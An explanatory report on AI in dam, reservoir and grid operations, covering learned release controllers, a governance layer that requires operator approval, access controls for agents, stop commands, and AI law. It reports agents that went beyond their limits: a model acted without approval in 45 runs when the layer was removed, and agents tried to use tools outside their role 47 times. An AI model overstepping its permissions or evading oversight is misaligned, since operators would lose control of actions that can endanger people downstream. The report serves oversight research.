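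For fast failures, a physical or automatic safe state is more dependable than a supervisor. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway big enough for the flow from both pumps would have kept the Taum Sauk embankment from failing by overtopping. The excess water would have run off safely without anyone having to notice the overfilling. A stronger structure can also help, as at Cabin Creek in Colorado, where pumps overfilled the reservoir but the dam of well-compacted rock survived.

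A safe state is harder to define for the gate at Cleveland Dam, because a spillway gate can be dangerous whether open or shut. Metro Vancouver designed and installed an emergency override for the gate in spring 2021. An override shortens the time needed to act, but if a person has to trigger it, they must still notice the problem first.

The owner has also given people a way to escape even if the gate isn't closed. It put up sirens and lights at six places along the river in 2021 and added a seventh in 2022. A fuller evacuation system is due in 2027, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program* (2026). The warning still has to be fast because, according to Metro Vancouver, the river can flow at more than 21 kilometres an hour, covering a kilometre in less than three minutes.

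## What do tests show about AI in water and power control?

Reservoir studies use simulations, mostly to measure whether an AI program makes better release decisions than existing methods. Recent work on power grids and cloud networks measures whether other software can stop an AI agent from acting without permission. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How does a program learn to release water?

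Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Bansagar Dam controller, describes a reservoir as states, actions and rewards. The state is the information available at the moment of decision, such as the lake level and the inflow. The action is the decision itself, such as how much water to release in the next hour, and the reward is the resulting score. Over many simulated years, the program adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, to increase this total:

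total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Because the total includes later rewards, a program can learn to wait. Suppose releasing a block of water would earn $100 today or $150 tomorrow, but there is a 20 percent chance that rain will fill the lake overnight and the water will spill unused. Ignoring γ, waiting is worth 0.8 × 150 = $120 on average, so the program learns to wait. If the designers also subtract $200 for each spill, waiting is worth 0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 200 = $80, and the program learns to release today.

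Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to water systems since the 1990s. *Fill-and-Spill*, a 2024 study of Folsom Reservoir, tested several newer versions and found two types that met the reservoir's demands robustly. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks, includes a simulated dam with one release decision a day. A learned policy avoided overflows much better than rule-based policies did. The task was to meet daily demand and keep the reservoir from overflowing, so the result provides little evidence about flooding downstream. *A Data-Driven Framework for Flood Mitigation*, by Tofighi, Gurbuz and colleagues, combines reinforcement learning with a model that predicts flood damage.

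### Did the program beat the operators on the Guayas River?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (2025) compares learned policies with ten years of actual operation in Ecuador's Guayas River basin. The basin's Baba reservoir holds about 70 million cubic metres and has two 21-megawatt turbines. Water from the turbines flows to a much larger reservoir, where a second power plant uses it. A gate can send up to 70 m³/s to the same reservoir, bypassing the turbines. If Baba gets too high, water flows over an ungated spillway.

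| Part of the method | At Baba |
|---|---|
| State | Lake levels, inflow for the current hour, and the previous hour's turbine output and gate opening |
| Action | A power target for each turbine and an opening for the gate, every hour |
| Reward | Revenue at Baba and estimated revenue downstream, minus penalties for high lake levels, poor turbine settings, frequent starts and stops, and large flows over the ungated spillway |

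The policies were trained on artificial inflows representing 1950 to 2015, then tested in a simulation of Baba's operation from 2015 to 2024. The highest-earning policy would have earned 9.43 percent more than the recorded operation, or about $14.5 million on top of $153.7 million over the decade. A different policy would have made the largest cut in the peak flow over the ungated spillway, from 1,136 to 1,035 m³/s, or about 9 percent. An owner therefore shouldn't expect either policy to produce both results.

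The gain may be smaller at the real plant. When the researchers fed the operators' actual decisions into the simulator, its total for economic gain was off by 0.89 percent. That error is small compared with a gain of 9.43 percent, but not compared with the weakest policy's gain of 2.13 percent. The simulator is also a neural network trained largely on records from the same decade, so the test didn't show how well it would predict what happens in unfamiliar conditions.

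The learned policies may also have had better information than the operators. Nobody measured the inflow to Baba directly, so the researchers calculated it afterwards from changes in storage and outflow. They gave the program the figure for the current hour, which an operator at the time would have had to estimate. Operators may also have made some less profitable decisions for good reasons that the reward left out, such as a repair.

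A method that works at one dam may not work at another. PPO, the learning algorithm that prevented overflows in *Gym4ReaL*, never performed satisfactorily at Baba, so the researchers used a different one.

In the Guayas study's simulator, the policy sets the turbines and the gate every hour, with no approval step. The researchers suggest that operators could choose among the trained policies as conditions or priorities change, though operators would then no longer decide each release. A live version would also need something like the release filter described earlier, because, as *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a learned policy is not guaranteed to respect hard limits in the worst case.

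### What does a language model add?

*MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) gives every reservoir in a river network its own learned controller. Each controller uses data from its own reservoir, a weather forecast and slightly delayed data from its neighbours. The system coordinates releases with three rules based on how starlings fly in flocks. "Alignment" favours releases similar to the neighbours', "separation" favours different ones so that the reservoirs don't all fail in the same way, and "cohesion" favours releases that together meet the river's ecological needs.

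A language model reads weather alerts, regulations and news, and adjusts the weights of the alignment, separation and cohesion rules. In a Californian dry season, for example, the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. When a storm approaches, they change to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Fu and colleagues trained the controllers on data from 2019 to 2023 and tested them in simulations of 2024. They compared MARLIN with other learning methods and with a central optimiser, but not with the people who run the reservoirs. Without the language model, MARLIN scored 78.9 percent on their performance measure, while the best of three rival learning methods scored 64.2 percent. With the language model, it responded to seven events, including storms and a drought, in an average of 3.7 hours each, compared with 12.8 hours for the other methods. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few water managers have evaluated the system.

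The published design has no step at which a person approves a release. Its text sources include social media, so a mistaken post about a chemical spill could change how a whole network of dams coordinates releases. The language model selects from prepared sets of weights, which owners and regulators could review in advance. Someone would still need the authority to declare that the storm weights apply, and the reservoirs in one river basin may have several owners.

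*Agentic AI for Reservoir Flood Dispatching* (Yan and Hao, 2026) presents a design with more room for human judgement. A user describes in ordinary language what the flood plan must achieve. Several AI agents interpret the request, and a separate layer calculates inflow, storage, gate discharge and downstream risk. An optimiser then weighs dam safety, ecological loss, downstream risk and how complicated each plan would be to carry out.

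The optimiser keeps a plan only if no alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one. Suppose there are three plans for the invented dam:

| Plan | Highest river flow (m³/s) | Highest lake level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 203.2 |
| B | 400 | 202.9 |
| C | 420 | 203.0 |

Plan B is better than Plan C on both measures, so the optimiser drops C. It can't choose between A and B, because that choice depends on how much downstream flooding is acceptable to protect the dam. If an agent recommends B anyway, it has made that judgement in place of the people in charge.

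Yan and Hao demonstrated the framework on an illustrative case, and its plans obeyed the physical constraints. One case doesn't show that the plans are better than an experienced dispatcher's. The framework proposes a scheme, so whoever has authority over the dam would still need to order the release.

Language models may also answer questions about physics more accurately than questions about rules. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested ten commercial models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. The models averaged 83 percent on power systems but only 70 percent on industry standards and 71 percent on engineering safety and management. Newer models have since replaced these and would probably score higher. But larger models outscored smaller ones by only 9 percentage points on industry standards,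 compared with 23 on hydraulics. A dam owner would be wise to give an agent the current water control manual instead of relying on the model's training.

### Does AI already control real gates?

An owner might say that AI "operates" a dam when the program only recommends a release. The practical test is whether the program can send a target gate opening to the programmable logic controller (PLC) without a person's approval. Lake Mendocino's forecast model can't do this. The Maeslant barrier's computer can, but it follows a fixed threshold rather than a learned rule.

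In other industries, companies usually use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that applications with little data tightly limited the actions the system could take. A budget hotel chain put its system into use only after reducing the output to a single discount that managers could understand. The survey covered three methods that learn from past records and found no confirmed case of a company using any of them as an unconstrained controller.

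According to the survey, some fields have no deployments because people there can't experiment cheaply or safely on live decisions and don't get fast, frequent feedback. Flood releases have the same problems. Routine hydropower scheduling has them to a lesser degree, because managers make those decisions every day and soon see the results.

Language models in safety-critical work mostly serve as assistants. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, describes most practical deployments as either a single assistant or one agent that passes tasks to others out of the user's sight. In dam safety, *A Human-AI Interactive Agent Collaboration Framework* (2026) uses agents to help review reports on water seeping through dams. These agents can't open gates, but their mistakes could mislead an engineer. *Making waves* (2025) goes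 further, presenting a conceptual framework in which teams of agents help manage reservoirs. It lists false outputs and governance among the obstacles.

Two of the researchers who developed the Chinese knowledge test work for a data company connected with hydropower on the Dadu River. That suggests commercial interest in the technology but isn't evidence that an AI controls the gates.

### How does the grid approval layer work?

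*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for high-voltage grid operators. The assistant works with a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission network that uses real measurements. A language model chooses which analysis to run, and a separate program, the governance layer, decides whether that analysis may run.

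A request goes through these steps:

1. The operator asks a question in ordinary language, such as what would happen if a certain power line failed.
2. The language model answers in a fixed format that permits only a tool request or a final reply.
3. The layer checks that the tool is one of nine permitted tools and that the inputs are valid.
4. If the tool only reads or analyses data, the layer runs it. If the tool has side effects, the layer pauses and asks the operator for approval.
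5. After any approval, conventional software does the calculation.
6. The layer puts the results into the reply and records every action.

By default, the model can take up to five steps before it has to give a final answer.

Approval uses a single-use code called a token. The layer ties each token to one operator, session, tool and exact set of inputs, and the token expires after five minutes by default. If the operator approves a simulation of one line failing, the model can't use that approval to simulate another line's failure or to run the same simulation twice. The operator approves with a separate action on the screen, so approval doesn't depend on how the language model interprets the conversation. The approval requirement draws on control room practice and on the EU's legal duty of human oversight.

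At a dam, a token could cover one gate and one target opening. Its lifetime would also matter, because an hour-old approval could take effect after both the danger and the legal authority had changed. At the invented dam's current release, the lake rises only about 1 centimetre in five minutes but enters surcharge in about 48 minutes. A dam owner could also make the token expire when the lake reached a set level.

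The layer also controls the numbers. It gives each calculated result a label, such as F1, along with its unit and time. The language model writes the label, and the layer replaces it with the value. If the model writes a number itself, the layer shows a plain summary of the results instead of the model's answer.

### How well did it work?

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including routine questions, simulations, requests that need approval, and cases with missing data or hostile inputs. They ran each task five times with one fairly small language model, for 590 runs in total. The system completed 93.7 percent of the runs successfully and never broke any of the four rules, which covered permitted tools, the step budget, approvals and numbers.

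Most of the clear failures came from the language model's choices. In 11 runs it picked the wrong tool or inputs, for example the electricity generation forecast when the operator had asked about demand. In three others it proposed simulating the failure of one line when the request was for two. The layer correctly held those three proposals for approval, but an operator who approved one without checking it against the request would have authorised the wrong simulation.

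The researchers then compared the full system with two reduced versions, running all the tasks three times on each:

| Result | Full system | Language model without the layer | Layer with fixed rules instead of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers in which the backend supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Ordinary analysis tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

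Without the layer, the model carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval. This shows that the model didn't ask for approval on its own. It isn't evidence that the model was trying to escape control, because most of these were ordinary requests and there was no approval system to bypass. When Mylonas and colleagues removed only the approval check and kept the rest of the layer, the model again carried out the action in all 45 runs.

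The last column can help an owner decide whether an agent is worth having. A simple program with fixed rules obeyed all the limits and still completed 77 percent of the ordinary tasks. The language model completed 92 percent, mainly because it handled requests that needed more than one step. The fixed program might be enough for a control room with a short list of standard questions.

In these tests, the layer that enforced the rules added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request, while an answer took roughly two seconds.

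### What do 1,416 clean runs prove?

The researchers also ran the 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Task success ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent, but no run broke a rule.

A record without failures doesn't prove that failures are impossible. The earlier calculation of how many failure-free tests a safety function needs also works in reverse. If *p* is the chance that the system obeys the rules in one run, the chance of *n* clean runs is *pⁿ*. For 95 percent confidence, set that to 5 percent:

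pⁿ = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/1,416) ≈ 0.9979

The system therefore obeys the rules in at least 99.8 percent of runs, with 95 percent confidence. It could still break them in about one run in 470.

The evidence is weaker for the approval rule alone, because only 180 of the 1,416 runs required approval. The same formula gives 0.05^(1/180), or about 98.3 percent, so the test can't rule out one failure in every 60 approvals.

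Both figures also assume that the runs are independent, but many runs repeated the same task. If the repetitions added no information, the 118 tasks would support a bound of only 97.5 percent. Mylonas and colleagues say their bounds apply to the fixed benchmark, not to live operation.

The design is a better reason for confidence than the statistics. Ordinary code checks each token, so the result doesn't depend on which language model made the request, and engineers can inspect the code. But the test assumes that the layer itself is trustworthy, and a programming error or an intruder with access to the layer could defeat the check. The researchers suggest formal verification as the next step, like that done for the Maeslant barrier's control specification.

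### What did the grid test leave out?

The approved actions were simulations of line failures and requests for new forecasts, and none opened a real circuit breaker. Someone can rerun a simulation that fails halfway, but a dam gate can jam halfway open, or the connection can fail after the gate has moved but before the computer receives confirmation. A program that then repeats the command could release more water than anyone approved. The layer does record the use of an approval and the completion of the action separately, which would help people find out what happened.

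The test also had no human operators. A program approved each proposal automatically, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a mistake. Automation bias could make people approve proposals too readily, especially after months of correct ones.

Correct numbers can make a mistaken proposal more convincing. In all 11 runs with the wrong tool or inputs, the figures were real backend results, but for a different question. The replies showed the source and time of each figure, so an attentive operator could have caught the error. A similar error at a dam would be using an accurate lake level from the wrong hour.

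The assistant's main convenience is that one typed request replaces five to eight actions on the normal control room screen. This could also weaken supervision, because some of those actions involve choosing a data source and reading the output, when operators could notice a problem. The researchers plan to measure in a control room study whether operators catch answers from the wrong source.

### Whose permissions should an agent have?

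A valid approval is of little use if the person who gave it had no authority to do so. Microsoft has dealt with a similar problem in its cloud network, where a wrong setting on one device can cause failures across a region. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of live use with more than 20 AI agents.

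Each agent works on behalf of a particular person and can never have more permissions than that person. An action has to pass three tests:

- The person is allowed to do it.
- The agent's own role allows it.
- The current situation allows it, for example because there is an active incident and the action affects no more than 10 devices.

The operators at Seven Oaks Dam ordinarily can't choose a release, so an agent working for them couldn't order one either. An agent working for Orange County's Storm Operation Center could in principle have that power, but the county could restrict it to drafting orders. Limiting an agent to the authority of the people it works for avoids putting the wrong human in the loop, provided the software's permissions match the legal ones.

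Microsoft's agents can read information from network devices but can't change them directly. To make a change, an agent can request a playbook, a set of fixed steps that people have written, tested and approved in advance. The highest-risk changes need approval from several people for each operation, and agents can't start that process. A dam's printed emergency schedule could serve as a playbook. An agent might recognise that the schedule applied, but it couldn't choose a different gate opening.

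Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in the eight months. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra permissions. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their role, mistakenly treating those tools as available, so the limits prevented real errors.

This is stronger evidence than the grid test in one respect, because the agents worked on live systems. But the company that built the controls also reported the results, and the count covers only changes made without permission. It wouldn't include a permitted playbook that someone ran at the wrong time. Many network settings are also easier to reverse than a release of water.

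The agents carried out about 450 operations a day. The highest rate of rule violations consistent with the grid test's results, one in 470 operations, would mean almost one violation a day. A rate that looks low in a benchmark could therefore be far too high for a busy control room.

The controls wrongly blocked 0.3 percent of legitimate operations. A wrongly blocked gate command could be dangerous during a flood, so operators need a way to act without the agent. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that the person behind an agent must be logged in, which can leave the agent without permission when something goes wrong at night. Another unsolved problem is that one agent may act on another's output. For example, a release agent with correct permissions could still follow a bad inflow estimate from a forecasting agent.

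### What must a stop command stop?

An agent may already have handed work to other programs by the time someone tries to stop it. Suppose the agent at the invented dam has approval to raise the release from 150 to 200 m³/s now, to 250 in an hour and to 300 in two hours, and it hands the later increases to a scheduling program. After the first increase, the operator learns that people are stranded downstream and presses stop. If the command halts only the language model, the scheduling program will still make the other two increases, doubling the original release.

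Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column from November 2026, puts the requirement in its title. Ordinary business software shows how much the meaning of "stop" can vary:

- ServiceNow lets an administrator switch an agent off, which prevents new tasks from starting.
- Puppet's *Stop a task in progress* explains that an ordinary stop lets runs that are already under way finish. Ending them immediately requires a "force" option.
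- In Unique AG's *Task Cancellation*, pressing the stop button sets a marker in a database, and the agent's software has to check for it.
- NoETL's *execution cancellation* describes programs that check for a cancellation again after they claim a command, in case the stop arrived in between. Users can also cancel a task together with all the smaller tasks it created.

None of these products was designed to move a spillway gate, but the differences would matter at a dam. If the software checked for a stop command only every 10 seconds, a gate moving at the Mărișelu limit of 0.03 metres per second could travel another 0.3 metres after the command, a fifth of its full opening in that simulation.

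Stopping everything at once can also cause trouble. Puppet warns that a forced stop can leave a system in an inconsistent state. At a dam, a plan might close one gate while opening another to keep the total release steady. A stop halfway through could leave both gates partly open and the river higher than either the old plan or the new one intended. Owners therefore need to decide in advance what should happen to each kind of unfinished work:

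| Unfinished work | What the stop command should do |
|---|---|
| Actions the agent hasn't yet proposed | Block them |
| Approvals that nobody has used | Cancel them |
| Commands waiting in another program | Remove them, including any smaller tasks they created |
| A gate that is already moving | Hold it, let it finish or return it, according to a rule the owner has approved for that gate |

The control system should then check the gate's measured position to confirm that the gate has stopped moving. A message that the agent has stopped isn't enough, because another program may be moving the gate.

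The river keeps flowing into the lake after the agent is stopped. At the invented dam, the lake would enter surcharge in under an hour with the release held at 200 m³/s. So a named person or an approved standing instruction has to take over the release immediately, and the stop command must leave the dam's separate safety function running.

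## What do AI laws and official guidance require?

Most owners can decide whether an AI system has a stop command and what that command does. European Union law will require some owners to have one starting December 2, 2027. South Korea has required human supervision of some AI in energy and drinking water since January 2026. Montana's legislature considered requiring a way to return to human control but ultimately required only a written policy. The most practical guidance comes from nine security agencies in seven countries and is voluntary.

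### When does the EU treat AI as a safety component?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program used by a power company falls in this group only if it is a safety component.

The EU rewrote that definition in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component can qualify in either of two ways:

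- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception could cover an optimiser that is meant only to earn more from a dam's hydropower but can open a gate, because a malfunction could drown someone downstream.

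The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. Under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, for example by detecting abnormal behaviour, preventing a dangerous start-up or triggering a safe stop.

The draft also limits the category to organisations that a member state has identified as critical under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Two dams could therefore run identical software, with only one of the systems classed as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls this "a narrow gateway". The seller may not know which customers have critical status, but the Commission says a customer can demand a compliant system in the contract without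 giving the reason.

In the draft, "water" means drinking water and waste water, and "electricity" includes generation. A hydropower dam or a drinking water reservoir can therefore qualify, but a dam that only controls floods doesn't fit any of the listed sectors. Neither does a storm surge barrier such as the Maeslant barrier, however many people it protects. The Maeslant barrier's present software would probably fall outside the Act anyway, because the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A machine-learning replacement would still fall outside this category, as would AI safety components in nuclear energy production, which the draft leaves to nuclear law.

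The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) aren't binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### Would an optimiser, a forecast or a gate controller qualify?

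Suppose a member state has identified the owner of a hydropower dam as critical. These are the probable results under the amended Act and the draft guidelines:

| AI at the dam | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| An optimiser proposes releases to raise revenue, a person decides, and separate equipment handles safety | Probably not |
| An optimiser sends commands to the gates itself | Probably, if a wrong command could endanger people |
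| A forecast of inflow helps to plan electricity sales | Probably not |
| A flood forecast triggers an emergency release | Probably |
| A flood forecast warns an operator, who has other sources of information | Unclear |
| A learned controller moves the gates to keep the lake below a dangerous level | Probably |

The optimiser that controls gates is the hardest case because the draft and the amendment support different conclusions. The draft excludes AI that optimises efficiency or cost and has no direct protective function, but the amendment includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The owner could cite the amendment's preamble to argue for exclusion, because it emphasises the provider's stated purpose. But the provision on failures that endanger health and safety is in the articles of the law, which carry more weight than a preamble or a draft guideline.

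Forecasting programs are difficult to classify because the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. A program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk. One that forecasts imbalances on the power grid is not, although the Commission accepts that the program's errors "can affect grid stability". Programs that look for anomalies in grid data are high-risk if they support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if they only add to the information that an operator checks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's help page, repeats both examples. A flood forecasting program at a dam could be classified either way.

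Under the draft, the availability of a backup that could prevent the harm is a relevant factor, so the owner might cite one for the gate controller. But a backup like the one at Mărișelu would be a weak reason to treat the AI as harmless, because a valid command to open the gate too far could still get past it.

Adding a human approval step doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the European Commission, classification depends on the system's purpose, and human oversight is a duty that follows from being classified as high-risk. Human involvement affects classification only by helping to show that the AI has a minor role, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But several of the Commission's low-risk examples depend on an operator making the decision, so the approval step may matter more in practice than the principle suggests.

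If one AI agent forecasts the inflow, another plans the release and a third sends the order, the draft also treats them as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

AI can also count as high-risk when it is part of a regulated product. A gate hoist might count as machinery, which the July amendment removed from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. An AI safety device sold with a hoist could then have to meet those requirements even if the dam's owner had no critical status.

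### What must the provider and the deployer do?

The Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A dam owner that buys a controller is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

An owner can also become a provider unintentionally. Suppose it buys an optimiser meant for revenue planning and connects it to the PLC that moves the gates. If the new use makes the system high-risk, the owner takes on the provider's duties. The original seller must provide documents, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

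The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document the design, build in logging and write instructions for use. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses compliance itself, without an outside body.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

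- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each gate movement, so a system with a human on the loop could comply. It also sets no response time. The power to "reverse" an output is little use once released water has gone downstream.

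Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health or safety, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

For a dam, the most important requirement in Article 26 is that the deployer assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". At a dam run like Seven Oaks, the operator would ordinarily lack the authority to override a release. The owner would have to assign oversight to someone in the office that decides releases, or get the operator advance permission to intervene. Article 26 leaves the deployer's other legal duties in place, so it doesn't transfer the release decision to anyone new.

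After a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report to the authorities within two days of learning of it.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products, enforce most of these duties. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies, which include many dam owners. If a company builds an AI agent on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office supervises that company, but national authorities still supervise an unrelated dam owner that uses the agent.

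### What does the delay to December 2027 change?

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses. The European Union's main reasons were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Without the standards, providers would have found it expensive to prove compliance. Until the duties apply, Article 14 does not require that anyone at a European dam or power plant have a means of stopping the AI.

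DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the amendment changes "the compliance calendar, not the direction of travel", which is fair for new systems but less so for those installed before the deadline. A high-risk system already in use on December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company could sell one controller in November 2027 and keep installing the same model at other dams for years without meeting Article 14.

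This exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A dam run by a state agency would have that deadline, while a privately owned dam with the same controller might have none.

Retraining a controller could cause disputes because the amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design when the code and equipment stay the same. If it doesn't count, retraining could greatly change an exempt controller without ending its exemption.

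### What did Montana's legislators remove?

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) began with a direct rule about human control. The version that became law, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is much weaker:

| | Bill as introduced | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, even in part | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
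| Human control | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No such requirement |
| Planning | A risk management policy with a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI | A reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework |
| Testing | Review and test the policy every year | No such requirement |
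| Timing | The deployer must ensure the ability to take back control when AI controls the facility | The deployer develops the policy after deploying the AI |

At the hypothetical dam, the lake reaches surcharge in about 48 minutes, so an hour-long handover would be hard to defend as "reasonable" under the bill as introduced. Under the law, however, the owner could write a good policy and still have no working switch, and the AI could start moving gates before the policy existed.

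The bill's preamble supports both versions. It notes that technology leaders had warned of a high risk to public health and safety from some uses of powerful computing. The introduced bill also listed the ability to shut down an AI system and restore human control as a "compelling government interest", which could justify restricting the use of computers. But the preamble also warns that governments were proposing far-reaching restrictions that might infringe rights to property and free expression. The legislature was creating a "right to compute", and a compulsory shutdown capability restricts how owners use their computers.

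The shutdown clause appears in neither argument, and the bill's text gives no reason why legislators replaced it. Flexibility is a weak reason for removing the whole requirement, because the introduced bill already allowed a reasonable time and required deployers to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause. A policy can still suit different facilities better than one rule can, since a return to manual control makes little sense for a relay that must act in a tenth of a second.

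Definitions in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) narrow the law further. AI is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the act doesn't define that phrase. Lawmakers elsewhere have used it for decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, so it may not cover opening a spillway gate, despite the obvious consequences. The definition of critical AI also excludes technology that makes recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy banning unlawful content. The law might therefore not cover an AI agent that told operators how much water to release.

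A plan prepared "under federal requirements" counts as compliance, and the act doesn't expressly require that plan to mention AI. The act also doesn't name an agency to enforce the duty or set a penalty for ignoring it. It probably doesn't apply to Fort Peck, the Corps's large dam on the Missouri River, because a state generally can't regulate how a federal agency runs its own facilities.

Montana law requires owners to consider guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but does not require them to follow it. The framework is voluntary, covers all kinds of AI, and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The law also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI.

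### What does South Korea require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for critical infrastructure are due to apply. It regulates "high-impact" AI, defined as AI that could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in a listed field. The listed fields include energy supply, drinking water production and the safe operation of nuclear facilities.

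A business that offers high-impact AI must have a risk management plan and measures to protect users. It must be able to explain the AI's results as far as technically possible, arrange for people to manage and supervise the system, and keep records of its safety measures. The act doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to take over.

A controller at a hydropower dam could fall under energy supply. Flood control isn't a listed field, and a release from a reservoir may be too far from the treatment works to count as producing drinking water. The duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A dam owner that only buys a controller for its own use may be a "user". The supplier would then have the main duty to arrange supervision at a dam it doesn't run.

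The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a business and order it to correct or stop a violation. The order would matter far more to a large power company than the fine for ignoring it, which is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What do the security agencies advise?

The most specific advice on AI and industrial control is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on December 3, 2025, and they name dam operations among the systems that can physically harm people. Their four principles are:

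1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff in its use.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, and what data and suppliers it would depend on.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing away from live equipment.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies distinguish AI that makes recommendations from AI that actively controls a system. Operators can pass a recommendation through their existing procedure for approving changes. Active control calls for more caution because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop but do not call for a ban. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because these models can invent plausible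 but false information.

The agencies suggest triggers for involving a person, such as a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. At a dam, the controller could require the operator's approval whenever the AI's inflow estimate differed from an independent gauge reading by more than a set amount. The operator would be interrupted less often than if they had to approve every release, but this check would miss an error that affected both figures.

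The guidance is more practical about AI failure than any of the laws. Owners should set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Supplier contracts should specify when AI features can be switched on or off, and leave that control with the customer. Logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines, which would help an owner explain who or what ordered a release of water.

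The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. An optimiser could then receive the lake level and propose a release, but an intruder who took over the optimiser would have no direct path to the PLC. A person or a separate filter would have to pass the proposal to the control network.

The document is voluntary. However, an owner could make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract, and a regulator with suitable powers could include them in its own rules.

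### Who must be able to step in?

| Rule or guidance | Who must be able to intervene | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | People the deployer assigns, with the competence, training and authority to do so | While the system is in use, from December 2, 2027, with exemptions for older systems | National market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office for some providers |
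| South Korea's AI Basic Act, for high-impact AI | People who supervise the AI under the business's arrangements | Since January 22, 2026, with no set response time | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
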